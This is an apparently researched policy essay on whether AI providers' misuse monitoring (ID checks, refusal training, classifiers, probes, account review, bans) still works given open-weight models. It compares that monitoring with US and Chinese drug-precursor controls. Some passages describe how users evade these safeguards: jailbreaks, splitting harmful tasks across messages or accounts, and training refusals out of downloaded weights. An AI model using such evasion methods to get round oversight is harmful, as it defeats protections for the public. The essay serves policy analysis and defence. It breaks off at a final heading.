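# Does monitoring AI use for misuse still work when open-weight models are available?

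## Chokepoint controls and how AI providers watch for misuse

Provider-side monitoring means that an AI company checks who uses its models, what they ask for and what the models answer. A company that finds misuse can block a request, close an account or report the user to the police. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, monitor their services for harms ranging from fraud and hacking to biological weapons. They can do so because these models are closed, which means that people can use them only through a service run by the developer or a licensed host, and every question passes through a company's computers.

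Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, alter and run the models without the developer seeing how they use them. A person whom one company turns away can therefore use an open-weight model instead. Governments faced the same problem long before AI, when they restricted chemicals used to make illegal drugs and bombs and some buyers switched suppliers or recipes.

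### A regulated sale

A chokepoint is a step that many wrongdoers must pass through and that a few suppliers control. For example, in most countries customers can lawfully get strong sleeping pills only from a pharmacy, where the pharmacist asks for a prescription, keeps a record and refuses the sale if something looks wrong. The rule requires customers to see a doctor, though nearly all of them are honest, and it hinders the few who want to abuse or resell the pills. Besides refusing the sale, a pharmacist who spots a forged prescription can call the doctor or the police.

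The refused buyer may try a website that asks for no prescription. This is displacement, in which a control causes the activity to move to another supplier, place or method, and it works if the next supplier does not check. The buyer may instead settle for an over-the-counter antihistamine that also causes drowsiness. Replacing the controlled input with a different one in this way is called substitution, and it works only as well as the replacement does.

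### From sign-up to the automatic checks

AI providers can start checking users before they type anything. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires some users to show an original government photo ID for a few uses, such as access to certain capabilities. They may also have to take a live selfie, and organisations must also give a registration number. Payment details offer a weaker check. A bank has usually identified the cardholder, and ten accounts that share a card suggest a single user. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that verifying identities may deter people from attempting anything illicit, but concedes that criminals can pass with stolen identities and that honest people with reasons to stay anonymous may lose access.

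The next obstacle is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals and rewarding the answers that people prefer. This costs almost nothing to run and works on the first request. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that refusal training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. A jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get round the training, can sometimes bring that knowledge out.

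Providers use classifiers, separate programs that read the user's input, the model's output or both and score them for signs of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each designed to detect one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, the company can stop the answer or give the model extra instructions that steer it away from harmful output such as malware.

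Reading everything twice takes a lot of compute, so the design problem is largely how to use less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic in which one classifier screens all traffic and a second, which needs more compute, rereads only the exchanges that look suspicious. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found one method that drew answers to all eight test questions about weapons in the detail an unguarded model would give. Expert attackers had done this against an intermediate version, with much effort and automated tools.

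The first stage can be a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. The model computes those numbers anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes made no more errors than a full language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model lowered the error rate further, though with wide margins of uncertainty. Google has deployed such probes. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the improved designs did little against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts until one gets through. Misuse for hacking is also hard to detect because a criminal's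 request can look much like a security engineer's.

A patient user can defeat any check that looks at one message at a time by splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 set-ups for monitoring AI agents on about 6,200 conversations, many of them split in this way. Given one harmful and one harmless conversation, monitors that judged the agent's actions would rank the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. But every monitor did poorly when a flag counted only if it came after the agent's first harmful step and no later than the completion of the goal. A later flag may still help to catch the user, but by then the agent has already completed the harmful goal.

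Providers can counter users who split a harmful task into several requests by reviewing whole accounts. Anthropic summarises each conversation and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an operation, such as an automated propaganda campaign, whose individual messages look innocent. This is much harder when a user spreads the requests over several accounts or companies.

### Why most flags are wrong

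Because misuse is rare, even a good classifier is wrong most of the time when it flags an account. Suppose 100 of a provider's 1,000,000 accounts are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 90 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones.

- Right flags: 90% of 100, or 90.
- Wrong flags: 0.1% of 999,900, or about 1,000.
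- Share of flags that are right: 90 out of about 1,090, or 8%.

So eleven out of twelve flagged users have done nothing wrong, and ten malicious accounts go unnoticed. If only 10 of the million accounts were malicious, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. With 100 malicious accounts, the provider would have to cut the share of innocent accounts it flags from 0.1% to about 0.009% for half of its flags to be correct.

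Test results therefore need careful reading. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is common in a benchmark built to study it but rare in real use, so they avoid measures that depend on how common it is. They report how much misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. At a 10% rate, the million accounts above would produce about 100,000 wrong flags. The 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues reached is per exchange, not per account, so a heavy user has many chances to trigger a flag.

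Having reviewers check each flag can remove most of the wrong ones. If they confirm 90% of the correct flags and reject 99% of the wrong ones, 81 malicious accounts and 10 innocent ones remain flagged. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes about 180 hours.

### People, bans and reports

At OpenAI, trained staff do the second review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or refer it for deeper investigation. Some investigations also start without a flagged exchange. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compares its own records with outside reports and monitors hacker forums. Where the evidence allows, its investigators work out who is behind an operation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, this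 step comes after the investigation and before the ban.

The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic counted 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Both totals include breaches of the terms of service and use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, and one person can open many accounts, so neither figure measures the number of dangerous people. Users appealed 398,000 of the 2026 bans and won 42,000 of those appeals, about one in ten. The great majority of banned users never appealed, so this share is not an error rate for bans in general.

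Providers make far fewer reports to outsiders. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases, most of them after an uploaded image matched a database of known material. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. AI companies also warn one another under a March 2025 agreement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's member firms exchange information about flaws in their safeguards, dangerous capabilities and threats, which can include information about the people behind those threats.

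In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Staff reviewed the account and the company closed it, but did not tell the police because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. The ban alone did not keep the user off the service, as they had a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, despite having a system meant to spot banned users who return. OpenAI's vice president of global policy described these events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026), and wrote that the company would have referred the first account to the police under its newer rules. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

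### What a download removes

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters the public can download and freely modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. The term is narrower than "open source" because the developer may keep the training data and much of the code private. The weights are what matter for misuse, because anyone who has them can run the model and cheaply train it further until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developer cannot recall the weights, and licence terms that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce against users it cannot see.

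| Step | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment checks | Provider can require them | None once a copy circulates |
| Refusal by the model | Present | Present at first, but the user can train it away |
| Classifiers and probes | Provider runs them | Run only if the user chooses to |
| Review of whole accounts | Provider holds the records | No accounts and no records |
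| Human investigation | Starts from the provider's records | Must start from evidence elsewhere |
| Bans | Provider cuts off access | Nothing to cut off |
| Reports to police or other firms | Provider can make them | Nobody sees the use |

Refusal is the only safeguard included in the download, and it works only against users who don't modify the model. The table describes people who run the model themselves, but many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could apply every check in the middle column if it chose to.

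Substitution and displacement tend to occur together here. Someone banned by OpenAI who opens an account with Anthropic changes suppliers and faces a new set of checks. Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids such checks but has to accept a different model, which may be less capable. The best open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by a matter of months, a gap known as the capability lag.

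### Four effects of monitoring

Blocking is the most visible effect of monitoring. When a user asks for help with something harmful, the provider refuses or closes the account, and the user does not get that help from that model. The provider can count how often this happens but cannot see what the user does next.

Detection can also lead to action elsewhere, such as an arrest, a warning to a victim, or a ban at another company. This effect depends less on whether alternatives exist, because a person who has described a plan to a monitored model has already left evidence, even if they later switch to an open-weight model that is equally helpful.

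Deterrence is the reduction in attempts that comes from fear of being refused, caught or reported. It leaves no record, so ban totals don't measure it. It helps only when people give up their plans, and its benefit is easy to overstate because someone who is afraid to ask ChatGPT may instead ask a model that nobody monitors.

Displacement reduces the benefit of the other three effects. When it is complete, the misuser does the same harm with another tool, and the provider can no longer see it. The Frontier Model Forum raises a similar concern about refusals, which may push malicious users to vary their methods and become harder to detect. Often, though, displacement is only partial, because the misuser takes longer, ends up with a weaker model, or gives up. Monitoring's net benefit is the harm the other three effects prevent, minus the harm that displaced misusers still do.

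### Pointless, or a useful nuisance?

People who expect monitoring to fail argue that one unmonitored supplier is enough to defeat it. Model weights are even harder to control than pills, since an illegal pharmacy has to find stock and ship it, while weights can be copied without limit at almost no cost. Misusers don't all need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one person can do it and publish the result. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members run these safeguards, accepts that they may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models and leave them unguarded. Monitoring would then still reduce honest users' privacy, and cause some of them to lose their accounts, with very little benefit.

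Many misusers may stay on monitored services even when open-weight models are available, because plenty of misuse is impulsive or lazy and happens on whatever service the person already has open. Running a large model at home also takes expensive hardware and some patience, although hosting companies remove much of that trouble. Evading a closed model's classifiers can also make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of hard science questions and found that its score fell from 74% to 49% under one evasion technique and to 32% under another. This evidence is modest because it covers only two techniques on one model, and the gap between them suggests that a better technique would lower the score less.

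The disagreement is largely about who causes the harm. If thousands of casual offenders each cause a little, monitoring that inconveniences them enough to stop half may prevent about half of the harm. But if a few determined groups cause most of it, monitoring could stop nearly all misusers and barely reduce the harm. Those groups may also be the ones who most need the most capable model, however, and having to use open-weight models that are some months behind can hinder them more than inconvenience does. A control is binding if it still changes what some misusers manage to do after they have adapted to it, and the same control may be binding for one kind of misuse but not for another.

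## Methamphetamine ingredients in the United States

Since 1989, the United States has restricted ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, two of the main ingredients of methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. Both are decongestants found in ordinary cold medicines, and methamphetamine makers relied on them for years. They are precursors, meaning chemicals with lawful uses that makers of drugs or explosives also need. Researchers have measured what happened after most of the restrictions.

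Methamphetamine is fairly simple to make from decongestants, but producing the decongestants takes a large and complex industrial process, so few companies do it. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, argue that because there are so few producers, laws against diverting the chemicals have a chance of reducing the supply of the drug.

### Each law and the gap it left

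A federal law in force from 1989 required wholesalers to keep records of their sales of listed chemicals and allowed the police to examine them. The law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in tablets, so methamphetamine producers turned to tablets. A law that took effect in 1995 covered ephedrine tablets and gave the Drug Enforcement Administration more oversight of suppliers. In 1996 and 1997 the controls were extended to medicines that combine a decongestant with other ingredients, with tighter rules on sales above 24 grams. But Congress exempted blister packs, and it kept the exemption when it lowered the limit to 9 grams in 2000. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that producers responded to each of these laws by moving to a source it did not cover. Many ended up using cold medicine from ordinary shops.

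Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a customer could buy and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required a register of buyers. The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 applied purchase limits nationwide from April 2006 and required registers and identity checks from September. Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and required a doctor's prescription. Some producers got round the purchase limits by "smurfing", in which each member of a group makes several small purchases so that no single sale exceeds the limit. An AI user who spreads a harmful project over several accounts does much the same.

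The table lists each control with the gap it left. Its last column draws mainly on studies that Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray collected in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025).

| In force | What came under control | What producers could still use | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Bulk powder | Tablets | Hospital admissions in California down 35% |
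| 1995 | Ephedrine tablets | Combination medicines | Hospital admissions in California down 48% |
| 1996–97 | Combination medicines, larger sales | Blister packs | No change after the 1996 phase; California admissions down 53% after the 1997 phase |
| 2000 | Smaller sales | Blister packs | No fall in treatment admissions |
| 2004–06 | Shop sales of cold medicine | Group buying, imports | 36% fewer laboratories after the state laws, no change in use |
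| 2010, Mississippi | Sales without a prescription | Imports | 77% fewer small laboratories, no change in price |

The hospital figures come from a series of studies by J. K. Cunningham and co-authors, who used interrupted time series, a method that projects the trend from before a law and compares it with what happened afterwards. They also looked at other drugs, because a fall that also appears for alcohol or heroin probably has some other cause. After the 1989 law, methamphetamine arrests in California fell 44%. Heroin and cocaine arrests fell too, but the law also covered chemicals needed to produce those drugs. Arrests for marijuana, whose production doesn't need such chemicals, did not fall.

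These gains wore off at different speeds. The drug's purity began to recover three years after the 1989 law and within five years had passed 80% of its old level. Hospital admissions fell after the 1995 law but started rising again after six months. The 1996 controls may have had no effect because they covered products that large producers hardly used. At that time, smoking the drug became 40% more common in California. Smoking had historically been linked to Mexican supply, so the increase suggests that imports were already growing.

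### The shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the federal government shut down a company that had been diverting chemicals to methamphetamine producers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) uses Californian data to track the drug's price and purity, hospital and treatment admissions, arrests, and drug tests on people under arrest, before and after the shutdown. The supply fell so abruptly that slower changes, such as those in fashion or policing, cannot easily explain the effects that followed.

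The price tripled, and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions and felony methamphetamine arrests each fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among arrestees by 55%. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, and those for alcohol rose slightly. So most users do not seem to have replaced methamphetamine with another illegal drug.

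It took less than four months for the price to fall back to where it had been. Purity and arrests recovered more slowly, as did admissions to hospitals and treatment programmes, but all of them were close to their old levels after eighteen months. A control that fails in eighteen months can still prevent a good deal of harm. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered at a steady rate over eighteen months, the shortage prevented four and a half months' worth of California's usual admissions.

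Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The Oregonian newspaper reached the opposite conclusion. According to Correctional News's *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, the newspaper found that crime and addiction fell together when federal agents interrupted the chemical supply in 1995–96 and again in 1998–99. However, crime was falling across the United States for most of the 1990s, so a fall during a shortage is weak evidence that the shortage caused it.

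It is harder to say which government action caused the 1995 fall in hospital admissions and purity. J. K. Cunningham's studies attribute it to the new rules on tablets, while Dobkin and Nicosia attribute it to the closure. Their estimates are nearly identical. Hospital admissions in California fell 48% in one study and 50% in the other, and purity fell by about 68 percentage points nationally and 70 in California. The studies almost certainly describe one shortage, to which both actions may have contributed, but Giommoni and colleagues count the actions as two effective interventions.

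In a later paper with Weinberg, Dobkin and Nicosia warned against using the events of 1995 to predict the results of ordinary enforcement. The methamphetamine shortage of the mid-1990s and a heroin shortage in Australia were probably the largest and most abrupt reductions in drug supply in any developed country in 40 years. A milder shortage may mainly affect light users, who find it easiest to stop and cause less of the harm.

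### Fewer laboratories, the same price

Dobkin and colleagues studied a more typical case, the state laws of 2004–2006. Because the laws took effect at different times, the researchers could compare states that already had restrictions with states that did not yet. They combined DEA records of laboratories and drug purchases with workplace and hospital drug tests, and adjusted for changes common to all states and for trends within each state.

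The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%. They affected small laboratories most, so production within the United States fell by less, about 25%. But the quality-adjusted price of methamphetamine did not rise, and neither the share of people testing positive nor the number of arrests for drug sales or possession fell. Dobkin and colleagues infer that users were getting methamphetamine from outside their state, which fits DEA evidence that imports from Mexico grew at about that time.

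Freylejer and Orr (2023), one of the studies Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, estimated how much imports weakened the controls' effect on prices. The controls raised American producers' costs by 114–190%. Imports' share of the market then rose from about 60% to 75–85% in the areas closest to Mexico, and from 40% to 60–75% in the areas farthest away. This reduced the controls' effect on prices by 62–83%. On these estimates, prices still rose by 30–35% near the border and by 40–55% far from it. Dobkin and colleagues found no price rise at all, so the two teams agree that imports undid most of the effect but disagree about whether they undid all of it.

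Mississippi's prescription rule of July 2010 is a cleaner test of what happens when a state nearly closes a source. The main study, *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015), estimated what would have happened without the rule by building a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted average of places that together resembled the state before the change. The average consisted almost entirely of Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky. The Cunningham of this study is Scott Cunningham, an economist, not the J. K. Cunningham of the earlier series.

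Over the following two years, the police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic state. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the team ran the same calculation for 48 other states and the District of Columbia, none of which had changed its rules in the same way. Mississippi's fall stood out more than any of theirs.

One weakness is that Tennessee borders Mississippi. If some producers moved across the state line, they would have raised the number in the comparison group and made the rule look more effective than it was. In 2012, J. K. Cunningham's team used a different method and estimated a smaller fall of about 50%. The team saw no change in nearby states, which suggests that few producers moved.

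The prescription rule had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine. Mississippi's prices were erratic even before 2010, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed. A large rise is unlikely, because the affected laboratories could make at most 200 doses at a time and roughly 80% of the methamphetamine in the country came from Mexico. The rule constrained people who cooked small amounts at home but had almost no effect on the supply. It would have looked like one of the most successful drug laws in the country if the researchers had counted only laboratories.

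Restrictions on shop sales inconvenienced people with colds. Jeffrey Singer, a physician at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government made an effective decongestant harder to get while methamphetamine production merely moved to Mexico and became more efficient. The evidence supports his claim that production moved, but imports already supplied about half the market before the restrictions, so the restrictions sped up the move rather than starting it.

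### Large producers and a different ingredient

Mexican groups had been building an industry that could mass-produce the drug, and their product was purer and cheaper than what American laboratories made. When Mexico also restricted ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, these groups switched to precursors that were easier to get and harder to control, according to Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market*. The main one is phenyl-2-propanone, or P2P. Governments restrict it too, but producers can make it from several other chemicals, some of which suppliers have designed to fall outside the lists of controlled chemicals.

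The new ingredient seems to have given producers a worse drug at first. Methamphetamine molecules come in two mirror-image forms, only one of which has a strong effect on the user, and producers depended on the decongestants to make that form. After Mexico tightened its rules in January 2005, J. K. Cunningham and colleagues found a 62% fall in the strong form among samples seized in the United States. It took roughly ten years for the substitute to yield a comparable drug. By about 2015, weak mixtures had almost disappeared from the American market, even though the decongestants were no easier to get.

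American laboratories could not compete. In 2019 the DEA recorded 890 methamphetamine laboratory incidents nationwide, not many more than the 766 small laboratories that police seized in Mississippi alone in the two years after the state's prescription rule. Nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States now comes from Mexico, according to a DEA official quoted in NewsNation's *DEA*. Tribuna's *ONU* (2026) reports a United Nations warning that Mexican groups are also taking their methods to Europe and Africa.

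Methamphetamine is now cheap and strong. *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission Public Hearing on Methamphetamine* (Caulkins, 2025) uses police reports from 2024–2025 to give average prices of $45.75 for a single gram, about half the price of a gram of cocaine, and $3.90 a gram for dealers who bought by the pound. In sentenced cases, purity averaged 91% among street dealers and 95% among high-level suppliers, so dealers hardly dilute the drug as it passes down the supply chain. Federal agents in Florida say that rising cocaine prices are pushing users towards methamphetamine, according to *Meth surge hits Palm Beach County as rising cocaine prices push users* (Hussey, 2026).

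These prices also suggest why making ingredients more expensive now achieves little. The pound price covers ingredients, manufacture and smuggling, yet per gram it is less than 9% of the street price. If dealers add a fixed amount per gram, doubling the pound price would raise the street price from $45.75 to $49.65. If they add a percentage instead, the street price would rise by more. Either way, a control that makes an ingredient scarce, as in 1995, can do far more than one that only raises its price.

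### Fourteen successes out of 37

The 1995 shortage and the Mississippi rule support opposite conclusions, so it helps to know which is more typical. Giommoni and colleagues searched 13 databases and other sources and found 26 studies, published between 2003 and 2023, that were good enough to include. Of the 37 interventions these studies covered, 14 were effective and 23 were not. Some of the effective ones doubled a drug's price, cut purity by 40% or reduced past-month use by 43%. The effects lasted from a few months to at least seven years.

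The failures had three main causes:

- **The wrong chemical.** In 2005 the US government restricted mixtures containing a chemical important to heroin production. Nothing happened to the heroin market, probably because producers were using the pure chemical, which had been under control since 1989. The rule may still have closed off a future substitute.
- **The wrong producers.** Limits on shop sales mainly reached small laboratories, while large producers did not buy their ingredients at pharmacies.
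- **Another source or route.** When the Czech Republic restricted cold medicines in 2009, arrests and poisonings did not fall. Organised groups appear to have bought the ingredients in neighbouring countries with weaker rules.

The results also depended on where in the supply chain a government acted. Five of the 10 controls on wholesalers were effective, compared with 7 of the 25 controls on shops. This comparison overstates how well the shop controls worked, because several of them count as effective for reducing laboratory seizures even though the price stayed the same. Both closures of companies that diverted chemicals, in the United States in 1995 and in Mexico in 2007, were effective.

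Substitution helps explain why some controls had longer effects than others. Methamphetamine producers can move their laboratories and change ingredients, and Giommoni and colleagues say that controls on those ingredients typically worked for four months to two years. Cocaine and heroin producers have fewer alternatives. After the United States restricted one chemical used to make cocaine in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little or no recovery for at least seven years. However, some studies in the same review found effects on methamphetamine that lasted more than two years. After the Mexican closure of 2007, past-month methamphetamine use in the United States fell by 45% and was still below its old level when the data ended in 2014.

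The cocaine result is so large that it needs confirming. In a 2015 commentary, Caulkins called effects of this kind "unprecedented and wholly unanticipated". Giommoni and colleagues propose checking other countries' data, where a real shortage should also appear because the rest of the world gets its cocaine from South America too. They also found a high risk that unrelated events had influenced the outcome in seven of the 26 studies. J. K. Cunningham led eleven of the 26, so the studies are not fully independent of one another.

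The review also doesn't establish how well such controls work today. The most recent intervention it covers dates from 2010, when producers had fewer ways to make their own precursors, and none of its studies covers fentanyl or other synthetic opioids.

### How well seizures, prices and purity stand in for harm

The most important outcome is how many people become addicted, fall ill or die. Researchers often have to measure something easier to count, and their choice of measure can determine whether a control appears to have worked.

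Laboratory seizures are the least reliable guide to harm. The number seized depends on how hard the police look as well as how many laboratories exist, and a seized kitchen laboratory may have supplied only a handful of people. Scott Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that clean-up costs, injuries and deaths from laboratories accounted for about $61 million of methamphetamine's $23 billion in social costs nationwide in 2005. Removing every laboratory without changing the supply of the drug would have avoided about 0.3% of the total. A count of banned AI accounts is a similarly poor guide to harm.

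Prices are better evidence about supply. Heavy users cut back only a little when the price rises, so a shortage should raise it sharply, and a steady price suggests that there was no shortage. But the DEA's prices come from undercover purchases rather than a representative sample, and if transport is cheap, a state's price may be weak evidence about the effect of that state's law. In 1995 the price also recovered within four months, more than a year before hospital admissions did, so the price alone would have suggested that the shortage was over by then.

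Purity affects how much of the drug a user takes, but here too the results depend on whose samples the laboratory tests. Samples from the police are usually more than 90% pure. Caulkins cites a study of 68 samples that users in Los Angeles brought to a drug-checking service in 2023 and 2024, in which the average purity was 57.9%. The lower figure may be specific to Los Angeles, or it may reflect dilution at the last stage of distribution, which the police rarely see.

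Hospital admissions, overdose deaths and drug tests measure the harm more directly, but they can show opposite trends. In the Los Angeles area, emergency department mentions of methamphetamine fell by 35% between 1994 and 1999, from 1,400 to 910, while U.S. Department of Justice figures show a growing share of arrestees testing positive. Both trends could be real, because arrestees are not typical of all users.

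The rate of overdose deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose from 0.3 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 10.4 in 2022, according to official figures in Drug Policy Facts' *Methamphetamine and Amphetamine-Type Stimulants*. Small American laboratories almost disappeared over the same period. Some of the people who died had also taken opioids, and nobody knows what the rate would have been without the controls.

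## Fentanyl ingredients and Chinese export controls

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid about 100 times as strong as morphine. Hospitals use it for anaesthesia and severe pain, but fentanyl from illegal laboratories is also involved in most fatal overdoses in the United States. It is hard to control because it is so strong that a few kilograms of the right precursor chemical are enough for millions of doses. China is the main source of these precursors, so efforts to restrict them depend on how far the Chinese government will act against the country's chemical companies.

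### A ban on the whole class

In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that US authorities seized from incoming shipments came from China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Sellers mailed the finished drug to American buyers. China had banned 25 fentanyl-type drugs by name, but a chemist could slightly alter the molecule to make a drug the ban didn't cover. *Controlling Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says there may be tens of thousands of such variants.

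In May 2019 China controlled fentanyl-related substances as a class. The rule lists four kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and covers any substance that results from one or more of them, including drugs that nobody has made yet.

Since the ban, US authorities have found almost no fentanyl arriving directly from China. But Mexican groups began making the drug from Chinese precursors, and the US rate of deaths involving fentanyl rose from 5.7 per 100,000 people in 2016 to 21.6 in 2021. The pandemic contributed to that rise, so the ban may have had some effect, but it clearly did not cause a lasting shortage.

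An earlier, narrower ban may have saved more lives. China banned carfentanil, an especially strong relative of fentanyl, in March 2017. Stobbe (2026) reports in *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* that University of Pittsburgh researchers concluded Chinese rules on the drug were an important reason US overdose deaths dipped in 2018.

### Seven listed chemicals

Governments control precursors internationally through a 1988 UN convention. Once the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs adds a chemical to the convention's Table I, an importing country can ask to be notified of each shipment before it leaves. The commission added two fentanyl precursors in 2017, three in 2022 and two in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service.

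| Year | Chemicals the UN listed | What producers turned to |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | NPP and 4-ANPP | Five unlisted chemicals |
| 2022 | 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl | The two remaining chemicals of those five |
| 2024 | 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone | Other unlisted chemicals |

China's white paper says producers adopted all five later chemicals to get around the 2017 controls. The UN therefore spent the next seven years listing the replacements for the first two chemicals.

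The last round shows that the process is slow even when nobody objects. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, had been publishing information about 4-piperidone since 2020. The United States asked for a listing in July 2023, complaining that traffickers kept switching to chemicals outside international control. *Changes in the scope of control of substances* (2024), a document prepared for the Commission, records that about 60 governments answered the INCB's questions and none opposed the listing. The Commission approved it in March 2024. China did not finish adding the two chemicals to its controls until June 2025, almost two years after the American request.

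A listing can still stop a shipment when governments use it. *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal doses* (Mishra, 2026) describes how authorities used the notification system to block a large consignment of a chemical listed in 2024.

### Names, classes and sellers

Controlling chemicals by name encourages substitution because the list is short and many other chemicals are usable. An honest supplier stops selling a chemical once it is listed, but a supplier who only wants to comply with the rule can offer an unlisted one the next day. Producers can also use the list to see which chemicals will attract attention. In its report on precursors for 2024, the INCB counted 147 chemicals in more than 500 incidents, and fewer than 15% of those chemicals were under international control.

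Listing a whole class of chemicals removes the easiest substitutions. US law controls 4-piperidone together with several families of chemicals derived from it. That definition already covered 1-boc-4-piperidone, which needed its own entry on the UN list. The INCB also keeps a watch list with extended definitions that cover common derivatives, but governments have not yet put the chemicals on that list under treaty control.

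A wide definition may include chemicals that honest firms need. This harm seems small for the two chemicals listed in 2024, since most governments that replied could not identify or quantify any legitimate use. It would be much larger for an ingredient of cold medicine. Even a wide definition covers only one class of chemicals, and some producers have moved beyond fentanyl to nitazenes, a different family of strong opioids. China has since controlled nitazenes as a class too.

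Duties on sellers apply to the sale, so they can cover chemicals that are not on any list. China has told online chemical marketplaces to register users under their real names, check advertisements and report suspicious ones to the police. These are know-your-customer checks, much like an AI company's identity checks. By June 2024 the authorities had blocked or removed more than 140,000 illegal advertisements and ordered 14 platforms to change their practices or close. In May 2026 they warned companies about eight chemicals that drug producers might try to obtain.

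Such duties work only to the extent that they are enforced. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US State Department reported in 2025 that China had often failed to act against companies selling unlisted precursors. The number of deleted advertisements is weak evidence of success, since sellers can post new ones.

### Deaths fall by 40%

US overdose deaths from all drugs peaked at 112,418 in the twelve months to August 2023. By April 2026 the twelve-month total had fallen 40.5%, to an estimated 66,937, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell 52%, from 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to 37,393 in 2025. Deaths also fell in Canada.

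In January 2026 Vangelov, Reuter, Caulkins and colleagues proposed an explanation in the journal Science. Their paper, *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, suggests that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade reduced deaths from mid- or late 2023, and that Chinese government action possibly caused it. They drew on several kinds of evidence:

- **Purity.** The average purity of fentanyl powder tested by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. If a gram of powder cost the same throughout, the price of the fentanyl in it more than doubled.
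- **Users' reports.** Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, searched Reddit forums for complaints of shortage. On the main fentanyl forum, the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads before July 2023 and in 143 of 3,993 afterwards, an increase from 0.1% to 3.6%.
- **Seizures.** The authorities seized less fentanyl.
- **Canada.** Deaths and signs of supply fell there at about the same time, although Canada had very different drug policies. A shared supplier would explain this better than any American health programme.

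Reuter's reasoning also depends on prices. If demand for fentanyl had simply fallen, prices should have fallen too, but Reuter said they had not, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews.

Some later evidence comes from urine tests rather than police samples. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports falling fentanyl concentrations among people starting methadone treatment. Weaker drugs could explain the decline, but so could people taking smaller amounts.

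The evidence that China caused the shortage is weaker. Stobbe called the paper "a bit speculative" because little information exists about what China did in 2023. The white paper describes a campaign that year against fentanyl offences, with extra inspections of cargo bound for certain countries. But the UN listed no new fentanyl precursors in 2023, and China stepped up its cooperation after the San Francisco summit in November, months after deaths began to fall.

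### Did purity drive the deaths?

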